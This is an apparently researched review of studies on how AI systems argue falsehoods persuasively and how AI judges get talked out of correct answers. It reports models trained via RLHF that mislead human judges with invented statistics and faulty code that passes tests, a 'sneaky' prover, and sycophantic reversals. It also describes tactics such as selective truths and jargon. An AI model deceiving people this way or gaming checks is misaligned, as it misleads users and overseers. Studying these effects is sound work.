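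However, some of the unflagged stories may have contained false statements, because fact-checkers can't review everything. The totals are also predictions of what people intended to do, not observations of who got vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from several experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on health intentions. Small effects can still matter when hundreds of millions of people see a story. Because people wrote these headlines, the study shows how well selective truth can work on readers, but not how well an AI can use it.

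### When the reader is an AI

Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their colleagues tested what happens when AI does both the arguing and the reading. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an early version of the study, defines the deception they studied as presenting statements that are each consistent with the facts but together make the reader think a false conclusion more probable than the true one.

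The later version, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,090 rumours from six news events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the 2014 siege of a Sydney café. An AI selected and arranged accurate reports about each event to make a rumour seem plausible, without presenting the rumour as established fact. Other models then read the reports and judged whether they supported the rumour.

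Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In the *Charlie Hebdo* case, reports mentioned that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present early in the attack and that he later died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, though neither report said so. In the Sydney case, a report mentioned 13 people alongside news about hostages, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of the judgments accepted the rumour after the model had expressed at least 80% confidence in its first reading of the reports.

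Asking two of the models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept rumours about *Charlie Hebdo*. The error lay in an extra inference, and a model that reasons at greater length may make more of these. Some newer models did better. In the early version of the study, Claude 3 Haiku accepted 91.5% of the rumours and its successor, Claude 4.5 Haiku, accepted 42.4%. Today's best models are much more capable than either and might accept fewer still.

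The study is limited as evidence about false claims. Many of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was unjustified even when it wasn't mistaken. An AI, rather than a person, checked that each report matched the record. The study also had no human readers, so we don't know whether people would have filled the same gaps.

### Why checking single statements misses these arguments

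A fact-checker who looks up each statement in a selectively true argument will find that every one is correct. The error is in what the persuader left out or in the step from the statements to the conclusion.

Omission can mislead even someone who reasons well about every fact they hear. Suppose a used car has ten features that a buyer might ask about, such as its number of owners or its latest inspection. Each feature has a 60% chance of being favourable if the car is reliable and a 30% chance if it isn't, independently of the others. A buyer who starts out 50% confident that the car is reliable, picks two features at random and finds both favourable should multiply the odds by 2 × 2 = 4, which raises their confidence to 80%.

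But a dealer who wants to sell the car will look through all ten features and mention two good ones. A reliable car has at least two favourable features 99.8% of the time, and an unreliable one has them 85% of the time, so hearing about two should multiply the odds that the car is reliable by only about 1.17. That raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to 54%. Checking the two features would confirm that both are favourable but would not reveal that the dealer had eight others to choose from. To correct the error, the buyer has to ask how the dealer picked the two features, or ask about the rest.

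The second way to mislead is through the step from statements to conclusion, and a checker often can't prevent this by removing a single statement. In a separate experiment on smaller models, Hu and colleagues deleted the post that had most influenced a model when read alone. On average, this reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in only 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they deleted a random other post. Usually the remaining posts still suggested the same conclusion.

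A post's influence is also a poor sign that something is wrong. When the researchers built fictional cases in which the evidence established the conclusion, the models responded to individual posts much as they did to misleading ones. A checker therefore has to look at whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

The researchers built a monitor that tries to find a post that would establish the claim by itself, and warns the reader if it finds none. Four models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims with the monitor's help and with an added option to answer "uncertain". Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the posts used real or fictional names.

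Much of that improvement may come from greater caution about every claim. The researchers counted "uncertain" as a correct response to a rumour, so a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66%. The models did best with fictional names, where they scored between 68% and 77% with the monitor. The monitor also found a post that directly established the claim for only 39% of the true claims. Even among the nine in ten true claims that stated a single fact, such as a number or someone's identity, it found such a post for only 40%. A reader who insisted on direct support would therefore reject most of the true claims.

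### Which of these works best

In a single conversation with a listener who doesn't check, the evidence suggests that an AI argues most convincingly with checkable claims, some of them invented. An AI free to make up evidence moved belief in conspiracy theories more than one restricted to accurate statements. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, though those claims were less accurate. True but selective claims seem to have between two fifths and two thirds of the effect of outright falsehoods, judging by the Facebook estimate and by the conversations in which Costello and colleagues' AI actually promoted the conspiracy theory while restricted to accurate statements.

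Selectively chosen true statements can persuade more people than a lie once listeners check claims. Suppose a lie persuades only listeners who don't check it, while an argument from true statements persuades 64% as many people but works equally well on those who check. The true statements then persuade more people if more than 36% of listeners check. In Liao and Sundar's study, nearly half of the participants checked when given an optional button to do so. This comparison combines very different studies, and real checks sometimes fail to expose a lie, which would raise the threshold. But it suggests that better fact-checking tools could make selective truth more effective than lying without making it any more persuasive than it is now. On Facebook, where fact-checkers flagged the plainest falsehoods, misleading stories that weren't flagged already had a far greater total effect than those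 that were.

Claims that nobody can check are the hardest to rank by how convincingly an AI can argue them. Bayes' rule suggests that a persuader's word alone should make listeners only slightly more likely to believe such claims, and the quiz forecasts fit that, but people may not discount them as much as they should. An experiment could settle this by having the same AI argue for one false conclusion in three ways, using claims that nobody can check, invented claims that listeners could look up, and true but selected facts. Half of the listeners would have a search engine. None of the studies described here ran this experiment or tested whether an AI that selects true facts misleads people as easily as it misleads AI models.

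## Are technical falsehoods easier to argue to people without the expertise?

Specialists can often refute a technical falsehood in minutes, but this helps other listeners only if they can follow the refutation or know whom to trust. A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 illustrates the problem. It starts with two equal nonzero numbers, *a* and *b*.

1. Start with *a* = *b*.
2. Multiply both sides by *a*, giving *a*² = *ab*.
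3. Subtract *b*², giving *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*².
4. Factor both sides, giving (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
5. Divide both sides by *a* − *b*, giving *a* + *b* = *b*.
6. Since *a* = *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1.

The error is in step 5, which divides by *a* − *b*. Because *a* and *b* are equal, this is division by zero, which is not valid. Someone who has forgotten their algebra will probably not find the error, and may not follow the correction either. They can still tell that something is wrong here because the conclusion is absurd, but most technical falsehoods sound reasonable.

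A listener's lack of expertise helps a persuader in two ways. A layperson may be convinced by an argument that an expert could dismiss after seeing the error. An opponent's correction should expose the error, but it gives the layperson little evidence either way if a false correction would have sounded just as technical.

Earlier experiments weakly suggest that the audience's expertise matters. DeepSeek seemed to do well on questions about finance and conspiracies, and GPT-4.5 argued about equally well for right and wrong answers to physics and probability questions that students felt unsure about. But neither experiment compared laypeople with experts.

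### Explanations that sound scientific

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which irrelevant scientific detail makes a bad explanation more appealing. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people how satisfying they found explanations of 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain it.

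*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for Weisberg's three groups: 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts found the good explanations less satisfying when they contained neuroscience.

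*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a related experiment in which people compared two explanations. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This result matters for debate, where a judge also compares two cases.

Later studies mostly confirm the effect. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students. In the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, and adding brain images did not raise them further. Several studies, including *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), found that the added length does not explain the effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. The effect tends to be weaker when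 people rate how convincing an explanation is rather than how satisfying it is, so irrelevant detail may help a persuader less than the satisfaction ratings suggest.

In an online experiment, Väth and colleagues had 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience lecturers and professors, rate explanations from −3 to 3. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings most among people with the least expertise. Based on the reported coefficients, it would barely raise ratings among people with a science degree and would lower them among people with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field.

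Expertise did not clearly help people tell an explanation from a restatement, though. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and restatements 0.20, and the gap did not grow significantly with expertise. Some experts gave restatements 2 or 3 points. Perhaps a neuroscientist easily recognises irrelevant neuroscience but is no better than other people at noticing that a psychological explanation lacks a cause.

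Extra detail can also harm a good explanation. Väth and colleagues tried the curse-of-knowledge example on 887 biology and biochemistry students over many years. On a scale from −2 to 2, students rated the good explanation 0.83 on average without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. An honest adviser who adds technical detail to look authoritative may therefore lose some of the advantage of being right.

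### What jargon hides

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) investigated why laypeople like explanations they can't understand, using nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In the first three, people rated explanations of phenomena such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation said only that crushing the candy can produce light, while a complete one described how crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, whose discharges lead to visible light. The researchers then added jargon, such as "charged leptons", to the explanations or replaced ordinary words with it.

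The table shows average satisfaction ratings, calculated from their statistical models.

| Explanation | No jargon | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |

Jargon helped only the circular explanations, closing about two fifths of the gap between them and complete ones, although different people rated the two kinds. Adding jargon to explanations that already described a cause had no effect, and replacing their plain words with jargon made them worse. An AI that can invent a complete false mechanism would therefore probably be more convincing if it described the mechanism in plain language and used jargon only where it had no mechanism to offer.

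According to Cruz and Lombrozo, laypeople notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. One of their examples is the claim that burning scented candles changes "base excision repair mechanisms", leading to bladder cancer. Base excision repair is one way cells repair DNA, but a reader who doesn't know this can still assume that the phrase explains how a candle might cause cancer. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have been relying on what the terms meant.

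Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so even for complete explanations, where it did not raise satisfaction, so seeming expert can't explain the whole effect.

The effect shrank when participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required the missing information, or tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. After trying to explain it, they rated circular explanations with jargon 0.42 points lower. Both exercises made readers notice what they could not explain. Asking an AI the follow-up question may not work as well, because the AI can immediately reply with more jargon.

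These experiments used short written texts and measured satisfaction, so they don't show how often jargon makes people believe something false. Jargon may also backfire in a conversation, because people who struggle to read a text sometimes start arguing against it.

### When training rewards convincing answers

An AI can become better at defending technical errors without anyone telling it to deceive. Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters overlook certain errors, this training can reward answers that contain them.

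Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had up to three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had up to ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the model was trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

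The table shows how often the judges approved wrong outputs. The researchers trained the reading model either on ratings of arguments about similar questions or on general ratings of chatbots.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

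Training made the models' answers and programs barely more correct, but overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first reading condition, judges choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

In a trial run, the researchers found that judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed even tests it had not seen, including all three to five that a judge wrote. Before training, its faulty programs typically failed a judge's first test.

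The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. This led judges to rely more on running tests, which the model had become good at passing. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not simply making less effort.

In the reading task, the trained model invented statistics and quoted selectively from the passage. It also contradicted itself less, although training had not made its answers right. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which gave judges an easy reason to reject it.

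Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not compare laypeople with experts. The students had relevant skills and still approved nearly half of the faulty programs. The readers mainly lacked time, since they could have found the answer by reading the whole passage carefully. More time would help less with a technical falsehood, because a layperson would first have to learn the subject. Current models are far more capable than these two, and developers may train them differently. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong.

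*Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI that has been misinformed may mislead more than one that lies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stood in for human readers, and GPT-4 helped them answer questions about long passages. Telling the assistant to lie subtly lowered the readers' accuracy by 3.6 to 7 percentage points compared with truthful assistance. Giving it a wrong answer as if it were correct lowered accuracy by 15.2 to 23 points. The researchers suggest that safety training made GPT-4 reluctant to lie. If so, technical errors that a model hasn't recognised could be especially persuasive, because nothing in its training discourages it from defending them.

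### False solutions written for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write false solutions on purpose, using school mathematics problems with known answers. This model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers alternated between training the verifier to recognise errors and training the prover to convince it.

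Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones had fewer and subtler errors, such as turning the words of the problem into the wrong equation and then solving it correctly. Kirchner and colleagues also gave sneaky solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each. The contractors usually judged them correctly, but less often in later rounds. This suggests that errors that fool a weak AI can also fool hurried people, but the result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

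The same training also made correct solutions easier to check. In later rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for reaching the right answer, its answers were still correct, but its solutions became long and largely unintelligible. An honest technical argument can therefore be less convincing than a false one because it is harder to read. The helpful prover wrote more clearly but solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness.

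Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the researchers trained new provers solely to fool the verifier, one with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round, while one with about a hundredth resisted every attack they tried after the initial round. A verifier can catch a prover's errors without being as capable as the prover, at least in school mathematics, where the researchers had an answer key to train it with.

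### The sign error and the proof checker

Technical claims are also easier to settle than many other claims, because a specialist or a machine can often check them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the faulty programs fooled judges in almost half of their checks, but automated tests, an average of 34 per problem, exposed the faults. Software can also check a whole mathematical proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

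Few people could have found this sign error, though anyone who has done school algebra understands what a sign error is. One of the withdrawn papers concerns "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", and a reader has to follow the argument to know which sign is right. Most people who read about the withdrawal had to trust the correction, as they would have had to trust the proof. A technical error can also spread, as with the two dependent papers, because a reader who accepts one result may accept others that rest on it.

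This was a mistake and not a test of persuasion, since OpenAI had not told the model to argue for anything false. But it shows how quickly people can find technical errors when they are able to inspect the work. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company had also warned readers that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. The program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the assumptions and what the proof has already established. In the false proof that 2 = 1, Lean would reject step 5, because cancelling *a* − *b* requires a proof that it isn't zero. Confidence, jargon and elegant writing don't affect the result, and the program can check a proof too long for any person to follow. Chen notes that some of OpenAI's results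 had no formal proof. The argument with the sign error was presumably one of them, since the program should have rejected it.

Proof checking could therefore turn one of the easiest kinds of falsehood to argue to laypeople into one of the hardest. It also offers a way to handle obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with an error nobody can locate, at least when someone can express the whole argument formally. The persuader has to supply a proof that passes the check, so the listener no longer has to find the error.

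### Errors in what a proof assumes

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true or that the formal statement means what people think it means.

Suppose someone asks for a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. A correct formal version would say that for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. Without "greater than *n*", the statement is trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*. The proof checker Lean would correctly accept a proof of this weaker statement, and an AI could then announce that it had a computer-checked proof of the twin prime conjecture.

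Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A proof that assumes both that *a* = *b* and that *a* − *b* is not zero can reach 2 = 1 without any illegal step, because no numbers satisfy both assumptions. Most people would notice a contradiction between two short lines, but one that depended on several pages of definitions could be much harder to see.

OpenAI's other corrections show that both kinds of problem occur in practice. The company revised 14 more manuscripts, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs, which a checker can help with. Others corrected the statement of a result or clarified its assumptions, which requires someone to decide what the authors meant to prove. The sneaky prover's mistranslated equation is an error of this second kind, because software given only the equation would find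 nothing wrong with the working.

Computer checking still leaves a specialist much less to inspect, because they can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original claim without reading a proof that may run to thousands of lines. A layperson usually can't make this comparison, and may assume that "computer-checked" covers it when nobody has examined it. An AI could mislead them by truthfully describing what the software had verified.

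### Medical claims

Technical arguments outside mathematics depend more on assumptions that software can't verify by logic alone. Suppose an AI recommends 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight and calculates that a 70-kilogram patient needs 1,050 milligrams. Checking the multiplication on a calculator would show no error, but if the right dose is 1.5 milligrams per kilogram, the patient would take ten times too much. A pharmacist might notice this immediately, while the patient would see only that the arithmetic is correct.

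Knowledge of the subject also affects how people interpret real evidence. Suppose that a trial detects a working treatment 80% of the time and wrongly reports a benefit 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. A specialist who gives an implausible treatment a 2% chance of working should raise that to about 25% after a positive result, while a layperson who starts at 50% should raise it to 94%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the layperson didn't know how unlikely the treatment was to work before the trial. An AI could exploit this by citing a real trial and leaving out why doctors doubt the treatment.

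*Acceptance of anomalous research findings* gives this lack of background knowledge as one reason people accept implausible results, and reports that explaining why a treatment is implausible reduces belief in those results. Laypeople can thus follow some technical corrections if someone presents them in a usable form. Irrelevant science can also affect what people intend to do. Väth and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Silas and colleagues in which explanations containing irrelevant neuroscience affected people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19.

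It is harder to say how much expertise protects people from an AI that argues for medical falsehoods. A good test would give the same false advice, and then the same correction, to doctors and patients who start with similar levels of belief. It would also need to vary where the error lies. If software checks only the calculations, an AI can still defend a false conclusion by reasoning correctly from a false assumption, and a patient may trust that conclusion more because the calculations passed.

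## Which false claims do AI judges accept?

Most of the experiments so far had human audiences, but AIs now often judge other AIs' work, because models write far more than people could read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a second model scores the chatbot's answers. AI judges also mark tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make unsupported claims about subjects such as law and medicine, using an automated judge that searches the web for evidence.

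The false claims that fool an AI judge may differ from those that fool people. The judge may reject false claims that many people believe. If it accepts a false answer that most people would reject, training will reward the chatbot for writing more answers like it.

### Familiar myths

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 popular myths, including that people use only 10% of their brains and that handwriting reveals personality. When the researchers presented each myth neutrally, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each endorsed 8% of them, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22% and GPT-4o endorsed 24%. The two human results, from an earlier study of psychology students, were 51% and 63%.

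The list may overstate how well the models detect false claims, because every statement on it counts as false, so a model that called everything false would have scored perfectly. A few of the statements are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm.

Still, the gap is wide, and training text may explain it. The myths come from a 2009 book that set out to refute all 50, and models were probably trained on many similar rebuttals. Koopman and Zuccon considered this explanation but could not test it, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

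A model that rejects a myth may endorse it after reading an argument for it. When the prompt included an AI-written passage in favour of each myth, endorsement rose from 8% to 51% for Gemini, from 22% to 65% for Llama 3.3 and from 24% to 41% for GPT-4o. Only Llama 4's rate did not rise, staying at 4%. Passages against the myths reduced endorsement to zero for every model except GPT-4o, which still endorsed 8%. The prompt asked for an answer "given the following information", so some of these answers may simply report what the passage implied.

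### Talking a model out of a correct answer

*The Earth is Flat because…* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how models respond to false arguments over several turns. The researchers started with questions that GPT-4 could answer, including some from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. They tested each model only on the questions it first answered correctly. They then gave it a false statement, followed by up to three messages that either repeated the statement or supported it with arguments GPT-4 had made up.

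The table shows how often a correct answer became a wrong one, averaged over the kinds of message. For the trivia questions, the researchers tried two versions of each falsehood. One only denied the true answer, and the other named a wrong one.

| Model | Trivia, true answer denied | Trivia, wrong answer named | Yes/no questions | Popular misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 10.8% | 16.8% | 20.7% |
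| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 63.3% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 59.2% | 36.6% | 62.8% | 33.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 67.8% | 56.7% | 75.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 83.4% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 62.4% |

The models resembled people in some ways. Messages that appealed to facts and logic worked best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, much as facts and evidence worked best on the British adults in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Repetition alone was never the most effective approach, and it had almost no effect on GPT-4. In the two small models whose confidence the researchers measured, the answers that changed also tended to be those the model had been less confident in.

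Denying a true fact misled GPT-4 about three times as often as asserting a specific wrong answer. For example, "Orlando Bloom did not play Legolas in *The Lord of the Rings*" is a denial, while "Orlando Bloom played Aragorn" gives a specific wrong answer. A model may have enough information about Aragorn to reject him as the answer, whereas a denial gives it no specific alternative to check. Denials also made models more likely to answer "don't know", which the table does not count as a wrong answer.

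Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, applied much the same procedure to six newer models, most of them small. Their yes/no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a text was hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, and also used GPT-4o to write the misleading messages. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one within four turns.

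| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.0% | 57.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1% | 71.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.3% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 95.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% |

The smaller Qwen model was harder to mislead on average than one ten times its size. The difference came mainly from the questions on hate speech.

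Psychologists have found that people hold an attitude more firmly after expressing it repeatedly, but AI models may differ. When Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence with each answer, average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. It rose in most of the others, especially for the two weakest models.

An instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments helped more. It raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60% to 95% on a set of cases chosen because they had misled models before. However, a judge that ignored every argument would score perfectly on such a test, but it would also ignore valid corrections. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues therefore test models with valid corrections as well as misleading arguments.

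### Agreement and real changes of answer

A chatbot may tell a user that they are right and still give the correct answer when asked the question directly. Researchers call the habit of agreeing with users sycophancy. To separate it from a real change of answer, Xu and colleagues asked the model the original question again after each message and left that question and its answer out of the later conversation. Huang and colleagues did the same.

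In 26% to 46% of conversations, depending on the question set, ChatGPT agreed with a falsehood at least once while its answer to the separate question stayed the same. This happened most often with popular misconceptions. Counting only ChatGPT's replies would therefore have exaggerated how many misconceptions it accepted.

A model that changed its answer would probably give its original one again in a new conversation, because the false messages were still in its context when it answered the separate question, and the procedure didn't alter the model itself. This matters little for an AI judge, because the verdict that counts is the one it gives after reading the argument.

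Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, show that an argument's effect on an AI judge can depend heavily on how it is presented. They first had models decide real court cases without hearing any arguments, then gave each model an argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had ruled against. In one version, the model read the case and the argument afresh. In the other, the argument came as a user's reply to the model's own verdict.

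With its larger allowance for reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its verdict in 11% of cases when it read the argument afresh, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning showed no such increase, changing its verdict in 17% of cases when it read the argument afresh and 11% when the argument came as a reply. A developer who uses Claude as a judge could apparently avoid many reversals by never showing it an objection to its own earlier verdict.

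Other experiments rely entirely on models' responses in conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five well-known facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They applied personal pressure and raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, but offered no evidence against the facts.

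The researchers got every model to abandon such facts, usually after three to eight turns in the earlier group. Some of the newer models took much longer and rejected the personal pressure, but eventually gave in to the philosophical doubts.

These results sound worse than they are. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted it as a success if the model gave way or suspended judgment in any run. They excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical, but they could not rule out that it was playing along without saying so. They didn't test people on the same conversations, so the study doesn't show that humans would have done better.

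### Do obscure facts give way more easily?

If models resist familiar myths because their training data includes the rebuttals, they should accept false claims more easily on subjects that few people have written about. The most direct support comes from a University of Arizona experiment described in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (Kelley, 2026). Researchers repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

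All seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude the least, although the university's announcement gives no rates. Some models accepted a false statement at one point in the conversation and rejected it at another.

The researchers infer that more training text on a subject makes a model more resistant. This is plausible, but obscure topics may also be harder because the model is less sure of the answer to begin with or because the subject requires more expertise.

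The results from Xu and colleagues only partly support the idea. The fairest comparison is between popular misconceptions and trivia where the persuader named a wrong answer, since both involve a specific false claim. Four of the five models were persuaded less often by the misconceptions than by the wrong trivia answers, although the difference was small for three of them. GPT-4, the strongest model, was persuaded almost twice as often by the misconceptions. The researchers had chosen trivia questions they considered easy, so the trivia was not especially obscure.

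The comparison also leaves out misconceptions that a model already accepted. ChatGPT first answered 65% of the misconception questions and 73% of the trivia correctly. If we multiply these figures by the shares of correct answers that the messages failed to turn into wrong ones, ChatGPT started with the correct answer and never switched to a wrong one on 37% of all the misconception questions and 38% of the trivia. A persuader would therefore have gained less by arguing for the misconceptions, but ChatGPT would have been about equally unreliable on both by the end.

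AI judges seem to be weak on technical questions. In the study by Huang and colleagues, all six models gave way more often on medical research (82% on average) than on general knowledge (57%). Few people write about the results of any one medical study, so this fits the idea that models are easier to talk out of obscure facts. But the researchers chose which questions to keep based on GPT-4o's confidence, so the other models may have been less sure of the medical answers from the start. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of expert-level questions was only 27% under sustained misleading persuasion.

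Models may also accept invented errors they can recognise. In *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem*, Evans (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Each model produced true and false statements about something such as a film or a book, then tried to verify them in a separate conversation. The researchers then mentioned the false statements as though they were true. Some described scenes that were not in the work, such as ones involving dinosaurs or time machines.

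According to an account of the research in Stuff (2026), models often accepted statements they had earlier identified as false. No one can have published a rebuttal of a film scene that a model has just made up, but the model could still reject the scene using what it knew of the film. Gaps in its knowledge were therefore not the only problem. The test looked at how models responded to a user's suggestion, so some of this acceptance may have been mere agreement with the user.

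An AI judge may be less likely to accept false claims about a subject on which it has no information than about one on which it has partial information. In its report on the HalluHard test, The Decoder explains that fragments of information can be enough for a model to give an answer but not a correct one, whereas a model with no information may say so. The test measures unprompted errors, though, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds when a model is presented with an argument.

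The evidence that models often yield on obscure or technical facts is stronger than the evidence that they reliably resist popular misconceptions. Models reject most familiar myths when simply asked about them, but a passage supporting the myth can reverse many of those answers, and in some conversations models even gave up the claim that the Earth is round. Most of these studies used older or smaller models, and Sokol and colleagues' results suggest that resistance is improving.

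### Judges that hear both sides

Suttle and Lillis also tested what happens when an AI judge reads an argument from each side. They used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote the arguments, and 20 AI judges decided the cases, though some of these were the same model set to use different amounts of reasoning.

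Because the courts had split, neither side's position counts as a false claim. The researchers instead measured how much the verdict depended on who wrote the arguments. They assigned the writers to sides at random, so each would win half the time if the writer made no difference. The more successful writer in each pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the gap between the writers was greatest, the figure ranged from 63% to 91%.

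An AI judge can look hard to persuade because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. The small model GPT-5 nano, run with minimal reasoning, seemed the least affected by who wrote the arguments. But swapping the order of the two sides changed its verdict 58% of the time, and reading a single argument for the other side afresh reversed it 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict much less often, 11% of the time after the swap and 7% to 11% after the single argument.

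The results for Irish law seem to contradict the idea about obscure facts. Models probably know less about Irish law than about American law, yet the writer mattered less in the Irish cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But if a judge needs legal knowledge to recognise the stronger argument, a smaller difference between writers doesn't mean the judge is harder to mislead. The differences between countries were also statistically significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons.

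AI judges also respond differently to styles of argument, so making more separate points may help a persuader with one judge and hurt it with another. In all four Qwen set-ups, the side that made more points won 55% to 59% of the time. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, that side won only 43% to 45% of the time.

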